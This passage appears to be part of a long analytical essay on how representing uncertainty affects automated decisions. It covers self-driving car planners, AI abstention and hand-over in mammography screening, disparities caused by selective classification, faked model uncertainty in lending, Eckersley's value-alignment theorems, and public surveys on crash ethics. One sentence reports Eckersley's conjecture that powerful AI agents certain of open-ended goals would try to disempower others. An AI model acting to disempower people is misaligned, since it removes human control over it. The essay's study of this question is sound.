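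Geisslinger and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply, but Geisslinger's dissertation, submitted in October 2023, answers part of the criticism. It shows the conflicts in the three choices described above and gives them as the reason for combining several principles. It also explains how he chose each principle for the model. He looked for principles that fit the legislation and official guidance and that he could express mathematically.

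Conflict between the principles isn't a serious objection by itself, because if they always agreed, one of them would be enough. A weighted sum also resolves every conflict in a definite way that anyone with the code can check, which isn't true of most human drivers' decisions. But the formula can't establish that its weighting of equality against total risk is right, and a survey average is a weak justification for it.

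The objection about context is stronger, at least for the worst-off principle. Rawls was concerned with how a society should be organised, not with single manoeuvres that last two seconds. He also gave the worst-off a priority that small gains to other people couldn't override, whereas in the planner their interests are one term among several and the others can outweigh it. The result may still be a sensible rule for a car, but Rawls's arguments give it little support. The mathematical requirement is also a questionable way to choose ethical principles, because it could exclude important considerations that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether someone consented to a risk.

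Paulo and Kirchmair later wrote a book on how to regulate moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. According to Hölzer, the book sets aside probabilities, including the chance that an object is a human being, to isolate the moral question. Hölzer objects that practical rules can't ignore probabilities. Legislators have to decide before a crash how much probabilities matter morally and how to weigh injuries of different severity. He is surely right about cases like the bag and the child. The Munich planner is at least built on definite answers to both questions, though one can reasonably reject them.

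### Risk from other people's point of view

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk using only the information available to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that this is unfair to people who have less information about the car than it has about them. Suppose a driverless car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and then cuts in. The car may have measured the gap precisely and be quite safe, but the people in the other vehicle have no warning, so the manoeuvre is dangerous from their point of view.

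They also say that the Munich planner doesn't account for differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. This seems mistaken, because its harm formula produces very different harm values for a pedestrian and for a car's passengers. Their point about differences in knowledge is still valid.

Their own planner therefore estimates the expected severity of each possible collision for the car, given the car's uncertainty about the other road user. It also estimates the expected severity for that road user, given how uncertain he or she probably is about what the car will do next. The planner assumes that other people expect the car to follow its planned path on average, with a spread that depends on the manoeuvre. It can then minimise the first estimate (the egoistic setting), the second (altruistic) or their average (collective). In every setting it also tries to keep the car close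 to its intended route and speed.

Tolksdorf and colleagues used 683 simulated scenes, 547 at T-junctions and the rest involving merging or motorway driving. They ran each scene once with the egoistic setting and three times each with the collective and altruistic settings, to cover low, moderate and high uncertainty among the other road users. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%, while raising the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7%. The purely altruistic setting put the car in considerably more danger without consistently making other people much safer than the collective setting did.

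At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car stopped to let the vehicle pass. When merging, the collective car sped up into a narrow gap if it assumed other drivers could predict its movements well. If it assumed they were less certain about its movements, it slowed down and joined behind them, where there was more room.

Sharing the risk reduced mobility very little. In the T-junction scenes, the collective car travelled an average of 51.7 to 52.0 metres, compared with 52.3 for the egoistic car. In the merging scenes, it sometimes travelled further than the egoistic car. These figures weaken the argument that carmakers must sacrifice usefulness to build cars that share risk, at least when other traffic behaves as it did in the simulation.

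However, minimising the average of the two estimates is equivalent to minimising their total, so the study doesn't test equality or priority for the worst-off. The percentages also measure the planner's own risk estimates, not injuries or crashes. A planner designed to reduce other people's estimated risk would naturally do better by that measure than one that ignores it. The size of the trade-off is more informative, since it suggests that small sacrifices by the car can greatly reduce the estimated risk to others.

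The researchers also set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, because models that predict how others see a car are still at an early stage. A real car would have to estimate whether a cyclist had noticed it, and could easily be wrong. If it overestimated how well she could predict its movements, it would drive assertively when it should hold back. Premise 2 therefore applies to her beliefs as well as her movements.

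It is also unclear how much of the reduction is in danger and how much is in the fear of danger. Another driver's uncertainty can cause a crash if the driver is surprised and swerves. But the simulated vehicles never reacted to the car, so surprise could not cause a crash in any of the 683 scenes. If a manoeuvre is safe but looks dangerous, the people nearby still have some reason to object, because it frightens them. Their objection is weaker than that of someone the car has put at risk. A designer who measures both on one scale could make a pedestrian less safe to reassure a driver who was never in danger.

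## Letting the machine decline to decide

According to premise 4, abstention, hand-over and blame do not undo the gain from representing uncertainty. Abstention seems to add to the gain, because a system that estimates its uncertainty can leave its most doubtful cases to a person instead of always acting on its best guess. Whether this helps depends on which cases it leaves and who receives them.

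### Setting a confidence limit

The usual way to let a machine abstain is to set a confidence threshold. A classifier gives each case a label and a confidence, typically the probability of the most likely category. The system issues the label if the confidence reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. Raising the threshold usually makes the issued labels more accurate but leaves more cases undecided.

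Suppose that a piece of software and a doctor each read the same 1,000 scans, with these invented results:

| Software's confidence | Scans | Software's mistakes | Doctor's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | 600 | 12 | 18 |
| 80% to 95% | 250 | 30 | 40 |
| Below 80% | 150 | 48 | 30 |

Alone, the software makes 90 mistakes and the doctor makes 88. If the doctor takes over the scans on which the software abstains, they make fewer:

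| Confidence limit | Scans the software decides | Its accuracy on them | Scans left to the doctor | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 91% | 0 | 90 |
| 80% | 850 | 95% | 150 | 72 |
| 95% | 600 | 98% | 400 | 82 |

The software looks better with the 95% limit than with the 80% limit, but the 95% limit leads to ten more mistakes because the doctor is worse than the software on the 250 scans in the middle band. An engineer who looked only at the software's accuracy would choose the wrong limit.

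Reviews also take up time that the doctor could spend on other patients. If a mistake does harm M, a review costs R, and the doctor gets such scans wrong with probability q, the software should hand a scan over when

(1 − confidence) × M > q × M + R

With M = 100, R = 4 and q = 20%, the machine should hand over any scan on which its confidence is below 76%. This works only if its confidence is calibrated, so premise 4 depends partly on premise 2.

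The rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is a serious weakness. In the running example, "bag, 99%" passes any ordinary confidence limit, so the car would treat the object as a bag and keep its speed. Above the limit, the system still acts on its best guess. A better rule would compare the expected harm of each option, including asking someone.

### Breast screening in Germany

The largest real-world test of this idea comes from mammography. In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's images independently, and a conference discusses the case if either finds something suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could choose to use software from the company Vara.

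The software tags examinations as normal when it rates them highly unsuspicious. When it rates one highly suspicious, it shows an alert only after the radiologist has read the images and judged them clear. It gives no assessment of the rest, which made up about 39% of the examinations in the group with AI support.

With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. They also spent less time on examinations tagged normal, an average of 39 seconds compared with 67 for the others.

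The results are encouraging, but the study was not randomised. Radiologists decided case by case whether to use the software, and they used it more often for examinations that it rated normal. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 and the AI group had the higher recall rate, so the result depends heavily on the correction being right. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Vara. Much of the increase consisted of cancers still confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have caused harm. Invasive cancers increased by 7.8%, with a confidence interval that included zero.

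The study also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from abstention. Radiologists found 204 cancers, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women, after accepting one of the software's alerts, which appear when the software is confident. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway, but the alerts could account for most of the extra cancers found. Showing nothing on doubtful cases may have helped by not distracting radiologists, but the study didn't test that separately.

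Radiologists still read every examination in the study. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the 56.7% of examinations tagged as normal, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15.0% lower. But radiologists in the AI group found cancer in 20 women whose examinations were tagged as normal, and these women would have gone undiagnosed at that screening.

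A larger set of records shows the same trade-off. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied an AI system to old Norwegian images. If the programme had treated the lowest-scoring 70% as negative, it would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists found at screening (1.8%), or about one for every 6,700 examinations left unread. The same 70% included 34.5% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a woman is healthy, although the radiologists hadn't caught those cancers either.

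### What people do with the cases they receive

Other evidence on human–machine teams is mixed. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. By one measure, the AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its output did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. The output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the model was confident. When the model was uncertain, its recommendations worsened the radiologists' performance.

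Rajpurkar concludes that AI should read the cases it is confident about and clinicians should read the rest, getting AI advice only when they are unsure. The finding about uncertain recommendations supports withholding them. But the study seems to have tested AI assistance in general, so the proposed division of labour needs its own trial.

There is also evidence against dividing cases between clinicians and AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of human–AI teams in health care, which found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed the case to the other. The German radiologists read everything themselves, which made them more like the teams that did better, so their results may not apply to a clinic where software closes the easy cases alone.

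Abstaining on some cases can also change how people treat advice on the others. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice every time, while the other used an AI that sometimes withheld it and explained that it advised selectively. The researchers randomized when the AI abstained and kept the advice quality the same, so any difference had to come from people's reactions.

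People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, while people who didn't tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues think confident people find it tiring to keep reconciling the advice with their own opinion, and that abstention gives them a rest. People who find the task hard don't get that relief and have to make the decision alone.

All the advice in the experiment was sound, so people who accepted less of it probably made worse decisions. A bank that let its system abstain to protect inexperienced customers from bad advice might also make them less likely to accept good advice. Because the abstentions were random, the experiment can't show whether the protection would outweigh that loss.

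### Why abstention can widen gaps between groups

An improvement in the average can hide a loss for some people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested confidence limits on five collections of photographs, X-rays and texts where models were known to rely on misleading shortcuts. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model meant to detect the fluid may learn to look for the tube instead. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, whose illness may still be undiagnosed.

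Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets. But on a dataset of sentence pairs, abstaining in half the cases raised accuracy for the worst group of examples only from 65% to 75%, while accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

The explanation lies in how confident the model is when it is wrong. Here are three invented groups of 100 cases each:

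| | Right, confident | Right, unsure | Wrong, unsure | Wrong, confident | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 34 | 14 | 2 | 84% | 96% |
| Group B | 23 | 37 | 29 | 11 | 60% | 68% |
| Group C | 7 | 24 | 38 | 31 | 31% | 18% |

Abstention removes the cases in the two "unsure" columns. In group A this removes most mistakes. In group B it helps less, so the gap between A and B grows from 24 points to 28. In group C most of the confident answers are wrong, so abstention makes the remaining answers less accurate.

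Jones and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a group's results form a symmetrical pattern, such as a bell curve running from confidently wrong to confidently right, raising the limit steadily improves accuracy when it starts above 50% and steadily worsens it when it starts below. (The proof covers many other symmetrical patterns, though not all.)

This is a serious problem for premise 4. If the software misses a patient's illness but assigns high confidence to its result, the patient is never referred to the doctor, so the doctor's skill can't help. Hand-over protects people whose cases the software rates as uncertain, and the people it serves worst may not be among them.

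Jones and colleagues tested a remedy, which was to train the model to do as well as possible on its worst group. This made accuracy without abstention much more equal across groups, and abstention then improved the worst group's accuracy as well as the average. But the method requires someone to label the groups in the training data, and people may not have thought of patients without chest tubes as a group. The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones may rely less on shortcuts, but any model that makes its confident mistakes mainly on one group will have the same problem.

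### Handing over a short list

Software can also leave part of a decision to a person by giving them a short list of possible answers. Conformal prediction produces such lists, and a longer list indicates more uncertainty. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether the lists help people as much with cases about one group as with cases about another.

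Researchers recruited 600 people for three tasks: naming someone's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, naming it from a short biography, and recognising the emotion in an actor's voice. Each person answered 50 questions, either unaided or with one of three kinds of list. All the lists aimed to include the right answer 90% of the time. One kind met this target on average. Another met it separately for each age group or gender, an approach widely regarded among researchers as the fair one.

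The lists usually improved accuracy, but they helped some groups more than others. In the table, 1 means that they helped all the groups in a task equally, and higher numbers mean a larger difference between the groups they helped most and least.

| Task | 90% on average | 90% for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph, four age groups | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, two genders | 1.12 | 1.33 |
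| Emotion from a voice, two genders | 1.01 | 1.28 |

The lists meant to be fair were less fair in all three tasks. For photographs, they multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.37 when the person pictured was young and by 0.91 when the person was old. Someone who would have been right 60% of the time unaided would be right about 67% of the time for young people and 58% for old people. The decline for old people was not statistically significant on its own, but the overall pattern was consistent.

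Cresswell and colleagues attribute the result to the length of the lists. Some groups were harder for the model, so it could reach 90% for them only by adding more answers. In the photograph task, this increased the largest difference in average list length between age groups from 0.75 answers to 3.16. A long list gives the reader little help because it rules out few answers.

They recommend making the lists equally long for every group instead, although the lists for harder groups would then omit the right answer more often. In the experiments, differences in how often the lists contained the right answer had no clear connection with who benefited. But participants could choose an answer that wasn't on the list, and they learned the right answer after each question. A doctor who relies on the lists and rarely finds out what was wrong with a patient might not notice when the right diagnosis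 is missing.

### Pretending to be uncertain

An institution can also abuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly might alert regulators, so the lender sets its model to give them low confidence scores, then uses those scores to justify a long, demanding review that many applicants abandon. Its records show few rejections, so it appears cautious.

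Rabanser and colleagues showed that an institution can train a model to report low confidence for a chosen group while still predicting that group's outcomes correctly. Using loan records, they targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted to borrow for home improvements, about 2% of the cases. The model's overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after it, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

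The pretence shows up in the model's calibration. If the model assigns only 60% confidence to its predictions about a group but 94% of them are right, its confidence is far too low. The average error can still be small because the group is small. In the loan example, the expected calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029, but the error at the confidence level targeted by the manipulation was 0.114. Rabanser and colleagues therefore check each confidence level separately.

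A lender may refuse to show its model to an auditor, and an auditor can't simply trust the figures that the lender reports. The proposed solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The audit has four steps:

1. The lender commits to one model, so it can't swap in another during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies test cases with known outcomes, and the lender proves that its answers came from that model.
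3. The software measures the calibration error at each level of confidence.
4. The lender proves whether every gap is below an agreed limit. The auditor learns the result but nothing about the model's internal values.

For the small loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per test case, so an audit with 10,000 cases would take about 70 minutes. For a large image model, it took 333 seconds per case, so the same audit would take more than five weeks unless it were split across several computers.

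The audit works only if the test cases include enough people from the targeted group. An auditor with no records of young applicants with low credit scores can't discover that the model treats them differently. A failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty, since ordinary models are often badly calibrated.

Uncertainty can have the same effect on applicants even when it is justified. If a lender has few records of recent immigrants, its model may be uncertain about them for good reason. The audit will confirm this, but they will still face the long review. To protect them, regulators would have to check how long the reviews take and how they end, as well as whether the model's confidence is accurate.

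### No time and nobody to ask

All of these examples depend on someone being able to take over before harm occurs. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes an imaginary firefighting robot in a burning hospital. The robot can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a large supply of scarce insulin in another, but not both. If it waits too long, both rooms will burn.

A moving car is in a similar position. In the Tempe crash, the operator looked up about a second before impact, too late to stop the car. At that speed, a driver who needed four seconds to understand the situation would have travelled about 80 metres in that time.

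Also, if the planner abstains and nothing else changes, the car keeps moving at the same speed. In the running example, this is the same action the best guess would have led to, except that the driver now has to deal with the problem.

Slowing down is therefore a better response to doubt than an alarm alone, because it gives the sensors and the driver more time. A car can also abstain before a journey, for instance by refusing to set off in fog. The passenger can then drive, take a train or stay at home. This seems the most useful form of abstention for vehicles, although it doesn't help with a hazard that appears during the journey.

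The person who takes over must also be competent. A clinic without a radiologist gains little from software that refers the hardest scans to a nurse. Even experts may struggle with these cases, because what is difficult for a machine is often difficult for people. In the photograph task, Cresswell and colleagues found that people and the model had trouble with the same age groups. A hospital therefore can't assume that doctors will be as accurate as usual on scans that the software referred because they were hard.

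### Eckersley's impossible ranking

A better-known proposal concerns uncertainty about objectives rather than outcomes. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argued for this uncertainty in systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as weapons, software that allocates medical resources, and tools that assess the risk posed by criminal defendants. He considered trolley problems a distraction for driverless cars, because their engineers mainly have to identify obstacles from unreliable data and predict the effects of the car's actions.

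His argument starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes that contain different numbers of people. These theorems show that no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy several principles that most people find compelling. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles. With invented numbers for well-being, it works like this:

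1. Start with a million people who all have a well-being of 100. One principle is that some equal population with very high well-being is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose this is such a population, and that a well-being of 3 counts as barely worth living.
2. Raise the million people to 101 and add a huge number of people with a well-being of 1. Everyone who already existed is better off, and the new lives are worth living, so the result isn't worse than the original.
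3. Now give everyone a well-being of 2. If the number of added people is large enough, a principle against inequality makes this at least as good as the previous population.
4. Raise everyone to 3. Since everybody gains and they all remain equal, this is better still.

The last population must be better than the first. But the principle in step 1 makes the first at least as good as the last, so the four principles contradict each other. A system with a complete ranking has to violate at least one of them, whether programmers wrote the ranking or software learned it from people's choices.

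Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, such as that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thought it irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it. He answered the objection that a hospital's software never has to compare whole populations by arguing that bureaucracies and decision tools already face the same conflicts on a small scale. This is plausible for conflicts between total benefit and equality, but less so for conflicts over how many people should exist.

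### Partial rankings, uncertain rankings and menus

Eckersley proposed two ways to build uncertainty into a machine's decisions. One, a partial ordering, leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. MIT Technology Review gives the example of a military system that ranks both friendly soldiers and friendly civilians above enemy soldiers, but doesn't rank the two friendly groups against each other.

To escape a theorem like the one above, a system must leave at least two of the comparisons undecided. If it accepted steps 2, 3 and 4, it couldn't leave only the comparison between the first and last populations undecided, because those three steps together imply that the last is better.

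An uncertain ordering assigns probabilities to complete rankings. A system might give 75% to a ranking with friendly soldiers first and 25% to a ranking with friendly civilians first. Eckersley proved that when n principles form a cycle, at least one of them must have a 1/n or greater chance of being violated. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the principles, so their probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. With the four principles above, at least one must have a 25% or greater chance of being violated.

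A system that is unsure about its objective still needs a rule for acting. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option. A system with an uncertain ordering could take the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. He told MIT Technology Review that medical software could offer a menu of treatments, one that maximises life span, one that minimises suffering and one that minimises cost, and "hand the dilemma back to the humans."

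A doctor's choices can violate the same principles, so the menu doesn't remove the contradiction. But it lets a patient say whether a longer life or less pain matters more to her, which is a good reason to use it when there is time.

Eckersley conjectured, but didn't prove, that powerful agents with complete certainty about open-ended goals would almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents would try to disempower only people who threatened a wide range of objectives.

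The rule of asking for help when the margin is small addresses moral uncertainty, unlike a confidence limit, which looks similar but addresses factual uncertainty. Suppose a patient can have five painful years or three comfortable ones, and both predictions are certain. Even with every relevant fact about the outcomes, the software may still be unable to determine which is better.

Eckersley's theorems neither support nor refute the claim that representing uncertainty about outcomes improves decisions, because they would hold even if every outcome were perfectly predictable. A menu of options also needs good factual estimates. If a treatment offers an even chance of ten more years of life or almost none, listing it as "five years" hides what a patient would want to know before choosing.

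### Letting moral theories vote

Other designs for moral uncertainty let the system decide alone. In *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021), the uncertainty comes from disagreement between people. The method sorts people by their recorded choices into a few classes with distinct moral preferences. Martinho and colleagues imagined two systems that make public policy, one with a single set of preferences and the other uncertain between several, and found cases in which the two systems chose different policies. This shows that moral uncertainty can change a decision, but not that it makes the decision better.

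Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues, in *Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, let three moral theories vote on what a simulated vehicle should do. They compared two voting systems. In the first, every theory has an equal budget of votes, and the system can't choose a compromise that no theory ranks first. They judged the second system better. It adjusts the theories' scores to make them more comparable, and it can choose a compromise. One advantage of this design for a vehicle is that it doesn't have to wait for a person. But the tests were trolley problems in which it was certain whom each action would harm, so they didn't involve factual uncertainty.

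Szabo and Modgil connect the two kinds of uncertainty. In their example, the firefighting robot has to weigh utilitarianism against a rule that it must rescue anyone in immediate danger. The insulin could save dozens of people if a military blockade of the country continues, but the robot has too little time and computing power to predict this reliably. Szabo and Modgil propose that the robot give utilitarianism less weight when it evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates rescuing the patient, where the consequences are clear.

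If a robot's doubt about an action's consequences changes how much weight it gives each moral theory for that action, it can choose an action that scores lower under both theories. Suppose one action scores 100 under utilitarianism and 10 under a theory based on duties, while another scores 90 and 5. If doubt about the first action's consequences reduces utilitarianism's weight for that action to 10%, its combined score is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. The second action, with equal weights, scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 5 = 47.5, so the robot chooses it.

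Szabo and Modgil accept this and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the combined data. It looks more like a defect. A utilitarian can account for the doubt within the theory by multiplying the number of people the insulin would save by the chance that the blockade continues. If the insulin would save 30 people, saving it is expected to save more lives whenever that chance is above one in 30. The robot may not be able to estimate the chance accurately in the time it has, which is a reason to distrust its estimate, but not to think that the number of lives matters less.

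## Human judgement and blame when the machine knew the odds

Premise 4 also includes the claim that blame does not undo the gain from representing uncertainty. A self-driving car may choose a sensible speed, hit someone anyway, and leave a record showing that its software had estimated the risk. If people condemn its maker more harshly than a maker whose software never estimated the risk, carmakers will have a reason to stop estimating it. Whether they should stop depends partly on how good people's judgements are.

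### Braking in the lane or swerving

Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, asked 1,638 people in two experiments how a driverless car should behave when the consequences are uncertain. In the first experiment, according to *To Crash or Swerve?*, a Society for Risk Analysis press release published by Lab Manager, 872 people read about a car with a pedestrian suddenly in its path. The car could brake hard in its lane and risk hitting the pedestrian, or swerve right while braking and risk hitting a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. Some participants read that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50%, and others that the car's systems couldn't estimate it.

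If the two collisions are equally bad and the bystander's risk is 50%, a planner that minimises expected harm should stay in the lane when the pedestrian's risk is 20% and swerve when it is 80%. At 50%, it has no reason to prefer either. According to Lab Manager, more than 85% of participants chose to stay, and about 70% did so when the bystander's risk was unknown. Nobody chose to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's was 50%, and participants rated staying as more acceptable even when both risks were 50%.

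Participants' choices varied considerably with the pedestrian's risk when they knew both probabilities, but less when they didn't know the bystander's risk. Someone who treats an unknown risk as 50% would answer the same way in both conditions, so many participants probably weren't doing that. Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard an emergency stop in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it doesn't minimise expected loss.

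In the second experiment, 766 people judged the car's behaviour after learning what had happened. If the car had stayed in its lane, the outcome made no difference to what they thought it should do. If it had swerved, about 40% favoured swerving when it had hit no one, but fewer than 20% did when it had hit someone. The car had the same information in both cases, so by the evidence-relative standard the outcome shouldn't have affected their judgement.

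This threatens premise 4. In 100 emergencies where the chance of a collision is 80% if the car stays and 50% if it swerves, staying would hit about 80 pedestrians and swerving would hit about 50 bystanders. If people judge as they did in the experiment, each of those 50 collisions will convince many of them that the car should have stayed. A company that mainly wants to avoid blame would therefore program the car to stay, even though this would cause about 30 more collisions. The company may expect harsh treatment anyway, because other experiments have found that people consider a driverless car's action less justifiable than the same action by a human driver.

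The preference for staying is partly a bias, but there are also reasons for it. Lab Manager mentions that staying follows the ordinary rules of driving and leaves the car easier to control, which a comparison of 80% with 50% leaves out. It may also be morally wrong to redirect the danger towards somebody who was standing safely on the pavement. *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles*, from the Japanese traffic research association IATSS, gives priority to the passenger and the bystander when someone dashes into the road, because they took no such risk. It concludes that the creator of the driving system should not be criminally responsible if the car brakes straight ahead and kills the person who ran out. This reasoning is less suited to a child chasing a ball than to a reckless adult.

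A default of this kind needs no probabilities for the alternatives, but it applies only once a collision is close, so uncertainty estimates are still needed before then. In the running example, the car stays in its lane whatever it does, and the question is how fast it should go. Making an emergency stop for every object that might be a child would cause rear-end collisions and do more harm overall than slowing gently.

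### How people would divide everyday risk

Most driving involves no emergency, but a car's position in its lane still affects who is in danger. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a driverless car between two other road users by moving it left or right in 99 steps. The chance of a collision was always very small, and lowest in the middle, but any collision would kill everyone involved. The researchers varied how many people were in the cars on either side, sometimes replaced one of those cars with a cyclist, and sometimes told participants that they were riding in the driverless car.

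An invented example shows why the middle may not be best. The driverless car is empty, the car on the left has five people in it, and the car on the right has one.

| Per ten million passes | In the middle | Slightly to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the left car (five people) | 100 | 80 |
| Collisions with the right car (one person) | 100 | 125 |
| All collisions | 200 | 205 |
| Deaths | 600 | 525 |

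Moving right causes five more collisions but 75 fewer deaths, and participants moved in that direction. The car's average position was always nearer the vehicle with fewer people in it. By the trend line, it was about 11 steps off centre when the numbers were five to one. Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

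They did much the same when they imagined being in the driverless car, although leaving the middle raised their own risk. Krügel and Uhl invited some of them back to check whether they had understood this, and 92% of 108 knew that the middle was safest for them. Their choices were more generous than one would expect from the earlier finding that people prefer cars that put their own safety first. But accepting a tiny extra risk is much easier than accepting certain death, and the participants were only imagining being in the car. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the survey with participants who lose money whenever "their" car crashes.

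The basic result seems robust. In three earlier online studies, Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, found that people wanted cars to balance the probability of an accident against its severity. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) reports very similar preferences among almost 11,000 people in eight countries. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* reports that people choosing between a driver and pedestrians were more likely to save the pedestrians when the pedestrians faced a greater risk.

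So people want a car to weigh probabilities when it chooses its place in the lane, but many want it to follow a simple rule in an emergency. These preferences are compatible, because a swerve puts a particular bystander in serious danger within a second or two, while moving a few centimetres within the lane changes everyone's risk very slightly. A car could reasonably use its estimates to make emergencies rare, and then brake in its lane if one happens. But the positioning studies asked people to judge a car's position before any crash, so they don't show whether people would still defend that position after it had killed the one person in the car on the right.

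### Adding randomness to language models

If people are often unsure about moral dilemmas, a less confident machine might judge more as they do. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues tested this on 32 openly available language models in *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025). The models answered versions of the Moral Machine, a very large online survey in which a driverless car's brakes have failed and it must kill one of two groups. The groups differed in nine ways, including number, age, gender, fitness, social status and whether they were obeying the law.

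For each of the nine, the researchers measured how much the difference changed a group's chance of being spared, once for the people in the survey and once for each model. They then calculated how far apart the two sets of answers were:

distance from people = √(sum, over the nine differences, of (effect on people's choices − effect on the model's choices)²)

Next, the researchers made the models randomly ignore 5% or 10% of their attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. At 10%, 24 models moved closer to the human answers, seven moved further away and one did not change. The closest was a version of Llama 3, whose distance from the human answers fell from 0.69 to 0.52. A small Qwen model improved the most, from 1.81 to 1.30, but was still much further from the human answers than Llama had been without any randomness. Most of the gains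 remained when the researchers reworded the questions.

Kwon and colleagues attribute the improvement to a reduction in overconfidence, but their measurements don't fit this explanation very well. They split uncertainty with the formula used earlier for ensembles, total entropy minus average entropy, but they average over different dilemmas instead of over several networks looking at the same one. Compare two imaginary models:

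| | Probability of the first option | Average entropy (bits) | Total entropy (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% in every dilemma | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Model B | 90% in half of them, 10% in the rest | 0.469 | 1 | 0.531 |

Both models are equally sure of each answer. Model B has a higher total only because its answer depends on the dilemma. Randomness made the real models more like B, raising the total while barely changing the average entropy. They apparently became more responsive to the dilemmas without becoming less confident about each one. One Qwen model, for example, shifted from tending to save the smaller group towards saving the larger.

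Agreement with people isn't the same as ethical quality. Suppose the options in a dilemma differ in only two ways, which have effects of 0.5 and 0.1 on people's choices and 0.9 and −0.7 on a model's. The Euclidean distance between the model's effects and people's is 0.89. If a coin flip made the choices, both effects would be zero and the distance would be only 0.51. Judged by closeness to people, the coin flip would be more ethical than the model, even though it ignores whether an option affects five people or one.

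Human answers are also a doubtful target for a model to match. People in the Moral Machine tended to spare those of higher social status, so a model that treated a doctor and a homeless person alike would match their answers less well. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* concludes that the survey has methodological limits but that public preferences still matter for the ethics of driverless cars. Those preferences can be evidence of what people will accept without settling what is right. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether designers should copy human judgement or try to improve on it, and note that randomness made agreement with human answers worse on some of the nine differences, such as age.

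Added randomness isn't an estimate of outcomes either. The dilemmas state who will die in each case, so there is no factual uncertainty to represent. An estimate should also change with the evidence. The estimated probability that a shape on the road is a child should rise as the shape looks more like one, but a 10% dropout rate stays the same whatever the street looks like. Dropout sampling produces an estimate by comparing many runs on the same image, but in this experiment dropout only changed the answers.

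In the running example, a car could reflect its 1% uncertainty by braking hard for a random 1% of such objects and keeping its speed for the rest. Its expected harm would be 0.99 × 1.0 + 0.01 × 1.5 = 1.005, slightly worse than the 1.0 from always keeping its speed. A car that uses the estimate slows gently every time, with an expected harm of 0.4.

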